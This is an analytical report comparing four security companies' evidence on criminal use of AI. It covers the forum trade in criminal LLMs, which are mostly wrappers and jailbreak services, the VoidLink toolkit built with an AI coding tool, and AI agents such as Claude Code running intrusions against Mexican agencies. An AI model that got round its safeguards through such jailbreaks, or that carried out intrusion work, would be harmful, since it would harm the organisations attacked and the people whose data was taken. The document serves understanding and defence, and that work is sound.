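# Security companies' evidence on criminal use of AI: CrowdStrike, Verizon, Trend Micro and Check Point

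## How security companies learn what criminals do

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images, sound or video on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use one kind, the large language model (LLM), which produces text and code. Criminals can use an LLM for much the same tasks as office workers, such as drafting an email in a foreign language or fixing a faulty program, and can use other generative AI to imitate a voice or a face. Establishing that criminals could do this is easier than establishing how widely they do it and whether it helps them. Organisations that suffer an attack often keep quiet about it, so much of the public evidence comes from companies that sell protection against attackers. Four of these companies, CrowdStrike, Verizon, Trend Micro and Check Point, have followed criminal use of AI since 2023 or 2024. They collect different kinds of evidence, which often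 bear on different questions.

### The four companies and their sources

CrowdStrike, based in Austin, Texas, sells Falcon, a security product that customers run across their computers, cloud services and login systems. Falcon sends CrowdStrike records of activity, known as telemetry, such as programs starting, accounts logging in and files moving. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), two teams work on this telemetry. One searches it for intruders, and the other tracks and names the groups behind the intrusions. CrowdStrike also responds to intrusions at customers, reads online forums, and sometimes sets bait. In 2025, it left login details in a public code repository to watch what thieves did with them. Its account of a single intrusion can be detailed enough to give the second at which the intruder opened a web page. But telemetry covers only machines that send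 it, and CrowdStrike describes skilled groups that do much of their work from machines without a security sensor.

Verizon is an American telecommunications company with a smaller business in security consulting and investigation. Its yearly report on data breaches draws on other organisations' cases as well as its own. Almost a hundred organisations supplied anonymised data for the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), including firms that investigate intrusions, law-enforcement agencies and insurers. Verizon's analysts use the same terms to record who acted in each case, what they did, which system they did it to and what harm followed. They call a security event an incident if it compromises a system or data, and they also call it a breach if data demonstrably reached someone with no right to it. Flooding a website with traffic until it fails normally counts as an incident but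 not a breach, because the attackers rarely take data.

Pooling cases increases breadth but reduces detail. When a case record lacks a fact, Verizon marks it "unknown" and leaves the case out of that percentage, so each percentage describes only cases where the fact was known. Verizon's team calls the pool a convenience sample. It is not random, and publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to enter it than classified ones. The data also lags behind events. The 2026 edition came out in May and covers incidents up to the end of October 2025.

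Trend Micro, a security software company listed in Tokyo, has run its corporate business under the name TrendAI since March 2026 (Trend Micro, 2026). It has published four studies of criminal AI since 2023. The latest, *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, by its researchers Ciancaglini and Sancho, draws on malware samples, documented attacks and technical analysis of what is for sale on underground forums, the websites and chat channels where criminals trade tools, stolen data and advice.

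The goods on those forums include criminal LLMs, chatbots that sellers advertise as free of restrictions. WormGPT and FraudGPT are the best-known brands. Researchers cannot tell from the advertisement what the buyer gets, so they have to examine the product itself. The seller may run an independent model, or may offer a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its maker has trained it to refuse. The product may also be a wrapper, which passes the user's requests to another company's model and presents the answers as its own. KawaiiGPT, one of the services that Ciancaglini and Sancho describe, is a wrapper around commercial models such as DeepSeek and Gemini.

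Check Point, an Israeli security company, does similar research through its research arm. Check Point Research's *Exploring the State of AI in Cyber Security* (2025) combines its staff's reading of criminal forums with data from GenAI Protect, a Check Point product that monitors the requests employees send to AI services. Readers can confuse the two subjects because they appear in the same yearly publication, but the GenAI Protect data concern office workers who may be leaking company secrets and are not evidence of what criminals do. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) adds case studies of particular intrusions and programs, and an analysis of the communications of a ransomware gang, a group that extorts money by locking its victims' files.

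The four companies are not fully independent sources. Check Point and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both contributed to Verizon's 2026 data. Trend Micro's *TrendAI Partners with Anthropic to Extend Leadership in AI Security* (2026) announced a business partnership with Anthropic. Verizon's and Trend Micro's reports both include Anthropic's account of a state-sponsored spying campaign that relied on Claude. When two security companies describe an alarming case, both may be relying on one third party's observation, so the original source is worth checking.

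### Five meanings of "criminals use AI"

The claim that criminals use AI can mean at least five things: they talk about it, they buy or sell tools built on it, they use it to prepare attacks, it operates during an attack, or it changes how many attacks succeed. Each needs its own evidence, and proof of one is at best weak evidence about another.

Forum posts are plentiful and give direct evidence of what forum users talk about, but their number is a poor measure of crime. CrowdStrike counts how often forum users name each AI model, and those users include people with no criminal purpose. Mentions rise mainly when a company releases a new version, a service breaks down or users complain about performance. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) notes that forum activity makes up most of the observable evidence and comes mainly from people whose efforts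 are fairly crude, while capable criminals leave far fewer public traces. Researchers who rely on forums therefore probably get a fair picture of the less skilled majority but a poor one of capable criminals.

Advertisements, prices and customers' complaints provide evidence about the trade in tools. Sellers have good reason to exaggerate, but Trend Micro and Check Point run tests that can show whether a tool matches its description. An advertisement for an AI phishing kit still does not show that anyone bought it or used it on a victim.

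Before an attack reaches its target, criminals prepare it by researching the victim, writing the deceptive email, and writing or debugging the malicious program. This work takes place on the criminal's own computer or an AI company's servers, and a security company normally has access to neither. The best evidence is therefore the AI companies' logs, followed by working files and messages that criminals have failed to protect. This is why Verizon turned to Anthropic, which classified the activity of users it had sanctioned for malicious hacking. Such logs show what a user asked for, but they are much weaker evidence that the answer was used in a real attack. They also cannot cover people who run a freely downloadable model on their own hardware, because no company keeps a record of that use.

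Criminals can use AI during an attack through malicious software that sends requests to a model from the victim's machine, or through an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, that does the intruder's work. Security companies are better placed to observe AI use at this stage. Software that calls a model has to contain instructions for the model and a way to reach it, and an analyst who obtains the file can often read both. Agents are harder to recognise because they may issue the same commands a human intruder would type, and telemetry records the commands but not whether a person or an AI chose them.

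The last meaning, that AI changes how many attacks succeed, matters most to anyone deciding how worried to be, but it has the least evidence. A direct test would compare the success rates of otherwise similar attacks made with and without AI, and the four companies' routine data do not allow that. Verizon's counts come nearest, since they record outcomes and go back many years. But Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to Verizon's 2026 edition, points out that a case enters the data only if the attack succeeded, someone noticed it, it met the quality criteria, and a contributor had access to it. Because failed attacks are missing, nobody can calculate a success rate from the data. Percentages of breaches can also hide an overall increase, because if AI doubled every type of attack, each type's share would stay the same.

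Trends in a single type of attack also need careful interpretation. CrowdStrike (2025) reported a steep rise in vishing, in which an attacker telephones a victim to obtain access, passwords or money. An attacker can use a synthetic voice or rely on a persuasive human caller, so the rise alone is not evidence for either.

### Why victims seldom see the AI

A finished email or program does not always show how its author made it. A fluent phishing email may come from an LLM, a hired translator or a criminal who writes well. Bad spelling used to be a warning sign, and Verizon jokes that it now advises looking for em dashes instead. Any count of AI-written emails, including Verizon's, is only as reliable as the method used to distinguish AI-written text from human writing.

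The problem is, if anything, worse with malware. Check Point Research distinguishes malware that calls an AI model while it runs, which is rare, from the far more common kind that a criminal writes with AI's help. The common kind contains no AI once it is finished and behaves like any other malware, and analysts who take it apart may learn nothing about how its author worked.

In January 2026, Check Point exposed VoidLink, a toolkit for controlling Linux computers. It was so well made that the company's analysts first thought a coordinated team had built it over months. Then they found planning documents that the developer had carelessly left exposed, which pointed to one person directing a commercial AI coding tool. Check Point Research acknowledges that the analysts learned this from the security lapse, not from studying the malware. Without that lapse, VoidLink would presumably have been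 recorded as the work of a skilled human team.

Check Point Research also found that in most of its more recent cases, the use of AI came to light through the attacker's mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring, not through anything the victim detected. The known cases therefore overrepresent careless attackers and users of commercial services whose owners watch for abuse. They set a lower limit on criminal use but give little indication of its true extent.

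A breach record that doesn't mention AI is very weak evidence that the attackers didn't use it. Verizon's team, which had taken what it calls a "skeptic stance" on whether AI tools would make a measurable difference to real incidents, asks in the 2026 edition whether an organisation would notice attackers using them. Check Point Research advises defenders to assume by default that AI was involved in developing malware, even with no visible sign of it. That may be prudent for someone investigating an intrusion, but it would be useless as a rule for counting AI use, because every piece of malware would qualify and no evidence could ever reduce the total.

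### Commercial interest

Alarm about threats helps these companies sell their products, and they do not hide the connection. In the foreword to CrowdStrike's 2026 report, the chief executive describes the speed of AI-assisted attackers and then the need for "a single platform", which CrowdStrike sells. In a document for investors, CrowdStrike lists its new threat reports alongside product launches and partnerships. Check Point (2026) wrote an article on Reuters's website that cites the company's own research to warn of a widening security gap. Verizon also sells security, but it depends less on those sales than the other companies do.

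Security companies' commercial interests also affect which findings they publish. A company that searches a year of telemetry and finds little sign that criminals used AI has no obvious reason to issue a press release about it.

It would still be a mistake to dismiss the evidence on these grounds. Nobody outside CrowdStrike has its telemetry, and few organisations can match Verizon's range of cases. The companies also risk their reputations among knowledgeable customers and rival researchers if they get things wrong, though this is a stronger check on some claims than on others. Competitors can check a published analysis of a malware sample by obtaining the same file, but outsiders have to trust both the number and the definition behind it when a company publishes a count from private telemetry.

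Security companies that make alarming claims about criminal AI also make some of the field's most sceptical judgements, often within a few pages. Ciancaglini and Sancho begin by saying that criminal AI has moved from experimentation to "industrialization", but later doubt that many malware groups will adopt programs that use AI to generate their own code. Such sceptical judgements are a reason for extra confidence, because a company that profits from worry has little to gain by playing a threat down.

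The largest distortions tend to appear when a company summarizes its report in a press release. CrowdStrike's report gives a figure for the growth in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", its label for attacking groups it has seen using AI. Such a group can also attack without using AI. In the headline of its press release, CrowdStrike (2026) described the figure as growth in "AI-enabled attacks", which is a much stronger claim. CrowdStrike also misstated a number unrelated to AI in the release. The report gives a percentage increase in the number of software flaws exploited before public disclosure, but the release presents that percentage as the share of all flaws that attackers exploited before disclosure.

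Descriptions of Verizon's figures changed in a similar way. The report's opening page sums up the year as "Refinement, not revolution", but Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the press release for the same report, says AI is "fundamentally reshaping the cybersecurity industry". The report gives the share of breaches that began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, whether or not they used AI. The press release repeats that share but adds "in an AI world". Three days later, ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, attributed the whole share to AI-assisted attacks in its headline.

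## What Trend Micro and Check Point found on criminal forums

Trend Micro and Check Point both began reporting on criminals' use of ChatGPT in 2023, though Trend Micro had studied criminal uses of AI since 2020. They largely agree that forum users talk about AI a great deal and that much of the AI they buy is access to an ordinary commercial model. They differ on how quickly criminals are adopting AI, and by 2026 Check Point was making claims that forum posts alone could not support.

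### Trend Micro's four reports

In *Hype vs. Reality*, published in August 2023, Sancho and Ciancaglini concluded that generative AI was not disrupting the criminal underground the way it was disrupting industry. Interest was high, and Hack Forums, an English-language forum, had opened a section called "Dark AI", but its users mostly discussed ways around ChatGPT's restrictions or asked about criminal alternatives. Malware authors used ChatGPT much as other programmers did, to produce pieces of code. The seller of GoMailPro, a program that criminals use to send spam, announced in April 2023 that it could now draft messages with ChatGPT.

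The "No" meant only that the two researchers had not found criminals building anything new with AI. They did think AI had made it far easier to start out in cybercrime, because it writes code and foreign-language text for people who can't.

WormGPT was the possible exception. Its author announced it on Hack Forums in March 2023 and released it in June, at €100 a month or €550 a year, with a private installation for €5,000. He told Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime, that he had trained it from GPT-J 6B, a freely available model. On 8 August 2023 he closed the service and blamed the publicity. Sancho and Ciancaglini concluded that WormGPT was most likely the only real custom model on the forum, though they relied largely on its author's account and did not know what data he had trained it on.

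The researchers were more doubtful about the rest. In July 2023 a Telegram channel began advertising FraudGPT at $90 a month alongside three similar products, and by August it had removed all four offers. WormGPT alone had taken months to develop, so it seemed unlikely that one group had built four models at once and paid for the computing. The researchers also found no proof that FraudGPT worked, only promotional material and the seller's demonstration videos. They suspected that these products passed requests to ChatGPT or to Google's chatbot through stolen accounts.

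A forum user who said he had tested Evil-GPT, which cost $10, reported that it needed an OpenAI key, the code that identifies a customer's account. This suggested that it was a wrapper around ChatGPT. Another user pointed out that a wrapper could still be well worth the price if it came with anonymous access and a working jailbreak.

By May 2024 the researchers had firmer evidence about BlackhatGPT, which its seller presented as an original criminal model and demonstrated in a video. TrendAI's *Back to the Hype* (2024) reports that they connected to a web address visible in the video and found only an interface that sent a jailbreak to OpenAI's service. Other sellers, such as EscapeGPT's, said openly that they were selling a jailbreak. Their customers paid for anonymity and for someone else to replace the jailbreak whenever the AI company blocked it. Criminals seemed to have given up training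 their own models.

TrendAI gave three reasons why criminals adopt new technology slowly:

- They want an easy life, meaning the most money for the least effort and the smallest risk of prison.
- A new tool has to earn more than the tools they already have. Working well is not enough.
- They prefer gradual changes, because anything unfamiliar adds risk.

These reasons fit the lack of any successor to WormGPT, since training a model was expensive and jailbreaking an existing one still worked. They give less reason to expect adoption to stay slow, because a criminal who waits until AI pays better than the old methods may switch quickly once it does. TrendAI allowed for this in its forecast. It thought truly disruptive attacks were already possible but would probably not spread widely for another 12 to 24 months, until between May 2025 and May 2026 at the earliest.

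The third report, *Surging Hype*, followed within weeks. Its tone had changed more than its findings on chatbots. Sancho and Ciancaglini described abuse developing at a "blazing pace", but most of their new evidence concerned tools for faking images and video. Demand for criminal LLMs was growing "slowly but steadily", and they had still not seen a genuine one. WormGPT was back on sale in three versions, and they could not tell whether these continued the original project or only used its name.

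In their review of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho found that the market had calmed, with a few established sellers lasting and new brands no longer appearing every week. Sellers still offered jailbroken commercial models. Ciancaglini and Sancho knew of no criminal group running its own competitive model on its own equipment. CrowdStrike also concluded that home-made criminal models were often scams.

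The seller of Xanthorox, which cost $300 a month, insisted that it ran on local machines, but the researchers' technical analysis suggested that it used one or more mainstream models from companies such as Google. The actual product may have been better than the one advertised. Ciancaglini and Sancho note that people can download unrestricted models and run them at home, but that none was as powerful as the adapted Gemini model they believed Xanthorox was reselling.

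They were sceptical, for practical reasons, of malware that requests code from a model while it runs. The AI company can cancel the malware's API key, which disables every copy that uses it. Malware that runs its own model on the victim's machine has to download ten gigabytes or more, which the victim may well notice. The model may also return different code on each infected machine, and some of it won't work.

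They predicted steady improvement in 2026 rather than a sudden jump, with more reliable jailbreak services and better, cheaper deepfakes. The rise in AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026 counts against that forecast, at least on speed. The reasoning also had a weakness. If criminals mainly resell commercial models, their products improve whenever AI companies release a better model, however cautious the criminals are.

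### Check Point's reading of the forums

Check Point wrote about criminals' use of ChatGPT about five weeks after the chatbot's release and seven months before Trend Micro did. Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023) describes three cases from underground forums. One user posted a program that searched a computer for common file types and sent copies to a server. Another, known as USDoD, posted an encryption tool that he called the first script he had written, and confirmed that OpenAI's software had helped him finish it. A third showed how ChatGPT could help build an illegal online marketplace, using code that looked up cryptocurrency prices as an example.

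Check Point's analysts examined the first two programs and confirmed what they did, which is stronger evidence than the users' own claims. They also called the tools "pretty basic". The encryption script would have needed repairs before anyone could turn it into ransomware, and nobody showed that any of the three users had attacked a victim with what they made.

A month later, Check Point's *Cybercriminals Bypass ChatGPT Restrictions to Generate Malicious Content* (2023) reported that a forum user was selling access to OpenAI's models through Telegram. This was much the same business that Trend Micro described as dominant almost three years later.

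In 2025 Check Point's public message was more urgent than Trend Micro's. KBI.Media's *Check Point Research Launches AI Security Report* quotes Lotem Finkelstein, the research arm's director, on "the swift adoption of AI by cyber criminals". Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2025* gives more mixed evidence. It describes some criminal LLMs as wrappers around mainstream models and others as modified versions of freely available ones. Check Point's analysts suspected that HackerGPT Lite, which looked like an AI service for criminals, was a phishing site set up to rob its users. The makers of Rhadamanthys, a program that steals data, claimed to have added AI-powered text recognition, but when the analysts tested this claim, they found older machine-learning methods of the kind used to read scanned documents.

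Other findings support Finkelstein's view better. FunkSec, a ransomware gang that became prominent in December 2024, appeared to have used AI to write its malware. Its leader said AI powered at least 20% of its operations, but nobody outside the gang can check that number, and FunkSec was promoting its own chatbot at the time. Check Point also talked to a seller of automated telephone systems that hold conversations with victims. The systems cost about $20,000, and the seller supplied sample calls in Russian and Spanish. That is a high price for a working product, but it doesn't show how many criminals paid it.

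The companies disagree partly because they asked different questions. Trend Micro asked whether AI had given criminals something better than their existing methods, while Check Point gave more weight to the range of tasks for which criminals had begun to use it. GoMailPro, which appears in both companies' reports, can illustrate swift adoption, because its seller added ChatGPT within five months of the chatbot's release, or gradual change, because it was still a program for sending spam.

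### Which WormGPT?

The two companies disagree about how WormGPT was made. Check Point Research wrote in 2025 that it "was created by jailbreaking ChatGPT", whereas Trend Micro had accepted in 2023 that it was probably a custom model. WormGPT's author had denied that it was a ChatGPT jailbreak.

They were probably describing different products. Check Point illustrates its statement with an advertisement from a Telegram channel, and by then the original WormGPT had been closed for well over a year. Ciancaglini and Sancho found several Telegram channels and chatbots using the name, and thought it extremely unlikely that any of them descended from the original. Check Point's analysts also found a forum post offering to convert ChatGPT into "WormGPT", so the name could also mean a jailbreak that users applied themselves. If the products were different, Check Point was right about what a customer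 could buy in 2025 but wrong to say that WormGPT began that way. The evidence on the original is also thin, because it comes mainly from the man who was selling it.

In July 2026 Check Point Research wrote that a breach of WormGPT had exposed the payment details of more than 19,000 customers. Such a figure is unusual in this field because it counts buyers, not just advertisements. But the original WormGPT had closed in 2023, so the buyers may have been customers of a service that borrowed the name. The figure also doesn't show what they received or whether they used it in an attack.

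### Forum users in 2026

Check Point's findings from early 2026 are closer to Trend Micro's. According to Check Point Research, most forum users still asked AI models for malware the way they would use a search engine, and got unimpressive results. Many wanted to run a model themselves, so that no company could refuse their requests, ban them or keep records. Forum users estimated that this would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take 3 to 12 months of training, and they admitted that the models still made things up. One seller of hacking tools, who had a commercial reason to want an unrestricted model, called local models "more of a burden than something productive".

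Jailbreaks had also become harder to get. Forum users told people looking for a Claude jailbreak that the easy public ones had disappeared and that Anthropic closed the accounts of people who used them. Some sellers had moved on to packaged jailbreaks that target AI coding agents and are meant to last longer than a single conversation.

In July 2026 Check Point Research said that the market for purpose-built criminal LLMs had risen and then fallen because buyers found the products weak. Trend Micro's Ciancaglini and Sancho had written months earlier that the market was thriving. Demand may have dropped in between, but the companies also define the market differently. Trend Micro includes resold commercial models in the criminal LLM market, while Check Point treats the abuse of commercial models, including stolen accounts, as a separate and more popular route. Both companies think that criminals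 mostly depend on mainstream AI companies.

Check Point's study of The Gentlemen, a ransomware gang with more than 330 published victims by May 2026, is useful because it draws on the gang's own communications rather than on advertisements. Members compared Chinese commercial models to see which had the weakest restrictions. They discussed running a local model on stolen data but admitted that they did not know how. The administrator built a management tool with AI's help, in three days by the gang's own account, but warned the others that "you still need to understand what you are doing." AI was saving the gang work, though nobody knows how long the tool would have taken to build without it.

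### What forum posts leave out

Check Point Research warns that forums mostly show the activity of less skilled criminals. People post there to get help, build a reputation or attract customers. A capable developer with a subscription to a commercial coding tool needs neither advice nor an audience, and has good reason to stay quiet. Trend Micro's findings have the same limit. Its evidence that criminal LLMs are usually wrappers is strong, but it reveals little about people who never try to buy one.

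The number of forum posts about malicious AI tools doesn't measure how many criminals use them or how many attacks they carry out. KELA, an Israeli threat-intelligence company, reported in 2025 that mentions of these tools on criminal forums had tripled in 2024, a rise of 200%. But one seller can post the same advertisement on ten channels, and every reply asking whether the product is a scam adds another mention. A famous name such as WormGPT also attracts copycats, whose advertisements add mentions even if their products don't work.

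The starting level matters too. Sophos, a British security company, looked at four forums for *Cybercriminals Can't Agree on GPTs* (2023) and found only about 100 posts on AI across two of them, compared with about 1,000 on cryptocurrency over the same period. Many of the users whose posts it read were sceptical of the new tools. KELA and Sophos measured different things, but if Sophos's 100 posts became 300, AI would still be a minor subject on those forums.

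Mentions can also fall while use rises. Check Point says criminals have given up on branded criminal LLMs and gone back to mainstream chatbots. If so, a count of malicious tools would fall even if more criminals were using AI than before.

### VoidLink

Check Point's main example of AI use that doesn't show up on forums is VoidLink, a Linux toolkit that analysts first took for the work of a team. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) draws on files the developer left on an open server, including some produced automatically by TRAE, an AI coding tool from the Chinese company ByteDance. The files included a detailed plan for three programming teams and about 30 weeks of work. The earliest planning document was dated 27 November 2025. A test record from 4 December showed a working program of more than 88,000 lines, and by then someone had uploaded a compiled copy to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning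 service. The three teams seem not to have existed, and Check Point believes that one person directed the AI, which wrote nearly all the code in under a week.

The case for AI authorship is strong. Check Point's analysts compared the planning documents with the finished code and found that the two matched closely. They then gave the documents to the same coding tool, which began producing code similar to VoidLink's. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* calls the evidence "compelling".

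The speed is less certain. The developer appears to have given the AI a small existing program to start from, although the AI later rewrote it throughout. Cyber Security News, a trade site, also reports that researchers at the networking company Cisco found VoidLink-related victims from as early as September 2025, more than two months before Check Point thinks development began. There may have been an earlier version, in which case the week of development produced a rewrite and not a new program, or the attackers may have used other tools on their first victims.

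It is also unclear whether VoidLink is an example of crime. In its earlier *VoidLink* post, Check Point Research reported no evidence of real infections and suggested that the developer might have meant it as a commercial product. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, later saw attackers install it at technology and financial companies, but could not rule out that these were authorised tests of the companies' defences. VoidLink shows that a skilled developer can use AI to build advanced attack software very quickly, but it is weaker evidence that criminals are doing so.

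### AI inside live attacks

Check Point's July 2026 report made a larger claim, that AI now operated inside live attacks instead of only helping attackers prepare. Check Point Research took its five cases of AI in live operations from outside investigators, not from its own reading of forums, although Finkelstein's introduction says "we documented" such intrusions.

The cases vary in strength. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude had done 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Check Point notes that Anthropic published no technical traces that others could use to check this. The attackers were also linked to the Chinese state, so the case is weak evidence about ordinary criminals. In an operation called Bissa Scanner, attackers used AI to improve their scanning program and to pick out valuable victims, but by Check Point's description AI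 was not directly involved in the break-ins. In another incident, an AI agent copied a database within an hour, after the attacker had gained access. Attackers also used DeepSeek and Claude together against FortiGate firewalls in several parts of the world.

The breach of nine Mexican government agencies is the best evidence of a criminal using AI in this way. Check Point's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental* (2026) credits the investigation to another security company, Gambit. Check Point's *AI Has Crossed from Assistant to Operator* (2026), the press release for the July report, attributes the figures to "industry reports". Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one attacker seeking money reached roughly 400 million records, including tax and patient data. The attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break in and explore the networks, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to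 analyse the data taken from them. Gambit's investigators recovered records from the attacker's own servers that showed the instructions as well as the results.

The attacker typed 1,088 instructions, and the AI carried out 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. Check Point describes this as "minimal human direction", which seems too strong, because the attacker directed the AI throughout, giving about 32 instructions per session, or one for every five commands. The AI did most of the hands-on work and probably allowed one person to attempt something that would otherwise have needed several.

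## What CrowdStrike saw in intrusions

CrowdStrike's telemetry shows some of what criminals do inside a company's network, which forum posts reveal little about. The company's Global Threat Report covers the previous calendar year, so the 2024 edition is about 2023. CrowdStrike gives each attacking group a two-word name whose second word stands for a country or a type of attacker: SPIDER for criminals, CHOLLIMA for North Korea, PANDA for China and BEAR for Russia.

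### Two cases from 2023

CrowdStrike "rarely observed" generative AI supporting intrusions in 2023, according to its *2024 Global Threat Report* (2024), but it called its visibility "likely incomplete". The report describes two cases in detail.

In February 2023, CrowdStrike responded to a ransomware incident involving INDRIK SPIDER. The intruders had stolen passwords and keys from the victim's account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Logs showed that they visited ChatGPT while working in Azure's control panel, but CrowdStrike could only presume that they wanted help finding their way around. They also used Google, Bing and GitHub to work out how to extract the passwords, and nothing suggests that the theft depended on ChatGPT.

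In the second case, the evidence is the style of a script. Later in 2023, SCATTERED SPIDER broke into a North American financial company and ran a short script that downloaded identifiers for every user in the company's login system. Each command had one comment above it and a new line after it, a pattern that CrowdStrike matched to the output of Llama 2 70B, a freely available model from Meta. CrowdStrike concluded that the group "likely" used an LLM. This is weaker evidence than a log entry, because many human programmers lay out their code neatly, LLMs learned the habit from them, and CrowdStrike gave no estimate of how often such a match would be wrong.

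### The 442% rise in vishing

CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report* (2025) gives a 442% increase in vishing between the first and second halves of 2024. That means 5.42 times as many intrusions. The monthly counts cover intrusions that CrowdStrike's threat hunters detected:

| First half of 2024 | Intrusions | Second half of 2024 | Intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | July | 11 |
| February | 5 | August | 10 |
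| March | 3 | September | 33 |
| April | 10 | October | 55 |
| May | 20 | November | 64 |
| June | 9 | December | 93 |
| **Total** | **49** | **Total** | **266** |

The increase is real, but it started from a small number, and nearly all of it came after August. A few groups could account for much of it. CrowdStrike tracked at least six similar campaigns that year in which callers posed as IT staff, and at least four of those began by flooding the target's inbox with spam.

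In its press release, CrowdStrike (2025) wrote that AI-driven phishing and impersonation tactics "fueled" the increase, and it named CURLY SPIDER, CHATTY SPIDER and PLUMP SPIDER under a heading about generative AI.

The report does not support this. In the foreword, the chief executive lists vishing and generative AI as separate points and calls malicious use of AI "largely iterative and evolutionary". The four pages on telephone attacks never mention AI. CrowdStrike attributes the shift partly to better security software, which makes deceiving an employee more attractive than attacking a computer. It also found criminals advertising on forums for English-speaking callers with experience of running remote support sessions, so these gangs had evidently not replaced human callers with synthetic voices.

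The next chapter, on generative AI, describes two cases of impersonation. In February 2024, criminals used deepfake video of a company's chief financial officer and other employees to obtain $25.6 million. In May, someone apparently cloned a chief executive's voice to ask for payments. CrowdStrike took the May case from other organisations' reporting. It doesn't connect either case with the 315 vishing intrusions it counted in 2024.

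CURLY SPIDER's method shows how little technology such a call needs. In the intrusion that CrowdStrike describes most fully, the attack went as follows:

1. The victim received a flood of spam that appeared to come from charities, newsletters and financial companies.
2. A caller claiming to be from IT support offered to fix the problem.
3. The victim gave the caller control of the computer through Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote-help program.
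4. The caller checked that the computer could reach a cloud storage account where the group kept its malicious scripts, and downloaded them. This stage and the conversation took 3 minutes and 43 seconds.
5. The scripts changed the computer's startup settings and erased traces of the intrusion, which took six seconds.
6. The intruder created a hidden user account for returning later, which took another six seconds. CrowdStrike's threat hunters then blocked the account.

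No step needs AI, and CrowdStrike doesn't report finding any. The group could have used a chatbot to write the scripts or plan what the caller would say, and the victim's computer would probably not show it. But the attack was fast because the group prepared the scripts in advance and persuaded the victim to give it access.

CrowdStrike's most striking figure on AI and deception comes from an outside study in 2024, in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in phishing messages written by an LLM, compared with 12% for messages probably written by people. CrowdStrike also cites a second study, which found that phishing websites made by LLMs were about as hard to detect as those made by people. These experiments show what the technology can do, but not how many criminals use it. The gap in the first study also depends heavily on how good the comparison messages were.

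CrowdStrike's own cases from 2024 are more modest. In March a criminal sent spam carrying Snake Keylogger, a common program that records what victims type. An LLM had probably written the message template, and CrowdStrike called the case its "first confirmed instance" of a criminal using "likely LLM-generated content" in malicious spam. A ransomware group called APT INC used a data-destroying script that resembled LLM output and had no obvious public source. Another attacker probably used AI to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, but the exploit didn't work.

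Some attackers sought access to AI models. In two 2024 intrusions, they used victims' cloud accounts to look for models they could run or to request access to restricted ones, probably intending to resell that access. When CrowdStrike left login details in public as bait in 2025, one attacker used them to try to start a Claude model in seven cloud regions. These cases are consistent with Trend Micro's finding that criminals mostly depend on commercial models.

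### North Korea's IT workers

CrowdStrike's best-documented AI case is FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, a North Korean group that gets its members hired as remote software developers under false or stolen identities. The new employee has the company laptop sent to an accomplice, who keeps it running alongside many others in a "laptop farm" while the employee operates it from abroad. CrowdStrike found such farms in Illinois, New York, Texas and Florida. Some workers stole code or other company property, but most seemed to want the salary.

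AI can help at almost every stage. The group has used it to create LinkedIn profiles, including the photographs, and occasionally to deceive recruiters during applications. In interviews, many candidates gave answers that seemed to come from another source, which CrowdStrike thinks was probably an LLM. Once hired, the workers have used AI coding assistants to do the job and messaging services with AI features to manage several accounts at once, which helps when one person is posing as several.

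In its 2026 report, CrowdStrike lists ChatGPT, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and VSCodium among the group's AI tools, although VSCodium is a code editor and not itself an AI product.

Fake employees leave better evidence than most intruders because they are in view for much longer. An ordinary intruder may be gone from a network within an hour. A fake employee submits an application, has a public profile, sits through interviews, and then works on a laptop that the employer owns and can monitor. Investigators can compare all of these instead of inferring everything from the style of one script. Even so, the use of LLMs in interviews remains an inference, and CrowdStrike's descriptions vary in strength. The foreword to the 2025 report says generative AI "enabled" the fake candidates, while the chapter on AI says the group used it only "occasionally" to deceive recruiters.

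CrowdStrike responded to 304 FAMOUS CHOLLIMA incidents in 2024. Nearly 40% of them, or about 120, involved fake employees. These counts don't measure how often the group used AI. The group also posed as an employer and sent software developers a coding test that contained malware.

In its Threat Hunting Report of August 2025, CrowdStrike counted more than 320 companies that the group had infiltrated in the previous 12 months, an increase of 220%. This implies about 100 companies in the 12 months before. The 304 incidents in the earlier report can't be compared with the 320 companies, because they include incidents of every kind. The earlier report's count of about 120 incidents involving fake employees is closer to comparable and suggests rapid growth, though the periods overlap.

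AI probably contributed to that growth by letting each worker apply for more jobs and hold more of them. But the scheme also needs stolen identities, accomplices abroad and a large trained workforce. CrowdStrike points to the resources and staff North Korea put into the scheme, and to the minimal effect of indictments on the group.

The North Korean case provides little evidence about ordinary criminals, because North Korea needs foreign currency and can assign people to earn it slowly, through wages. A criminal who wants quick money has little reason to spend months doing someone else's programming, and so has less use for an AI coding assistant that helps keep a job. Other fraudsters could copy the fake profiles and interview answers, but the North Korean figures don't show how many have.

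### The 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries"

By 2026 CrowdStrike had moved from describing individual cases to reporting an overall increase. It observed 89% more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, but it does not define "AI-enabled" or give the number of groups that qualify or the number of attacks in either year.

The definition matters because the list of labelled groups can change. Suppose three groups had the label in 2024 and made 30 attacks in total. In 2025 they make 30 again, and CrowdStrike adds two more groups to the list after discovering that they have used AI. Those two make 27 attacks, the same number as in 2024. The total for labelled groups rises 90%, from 30 to 57, although no group attacked more often. Counting the same five groups in both years would show no rise.

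Relabelling alone is unlikely to explain the figure, because CrowdStrike also says that most groups that adopted AI increased their attacks compared with 2024. The figure is also larger than several other increases in the report, such as the 38% rise in China-linked activity and the 37% rise in intrusions aimed at cloud systems, though these categories may overlap with the attacks it covers.

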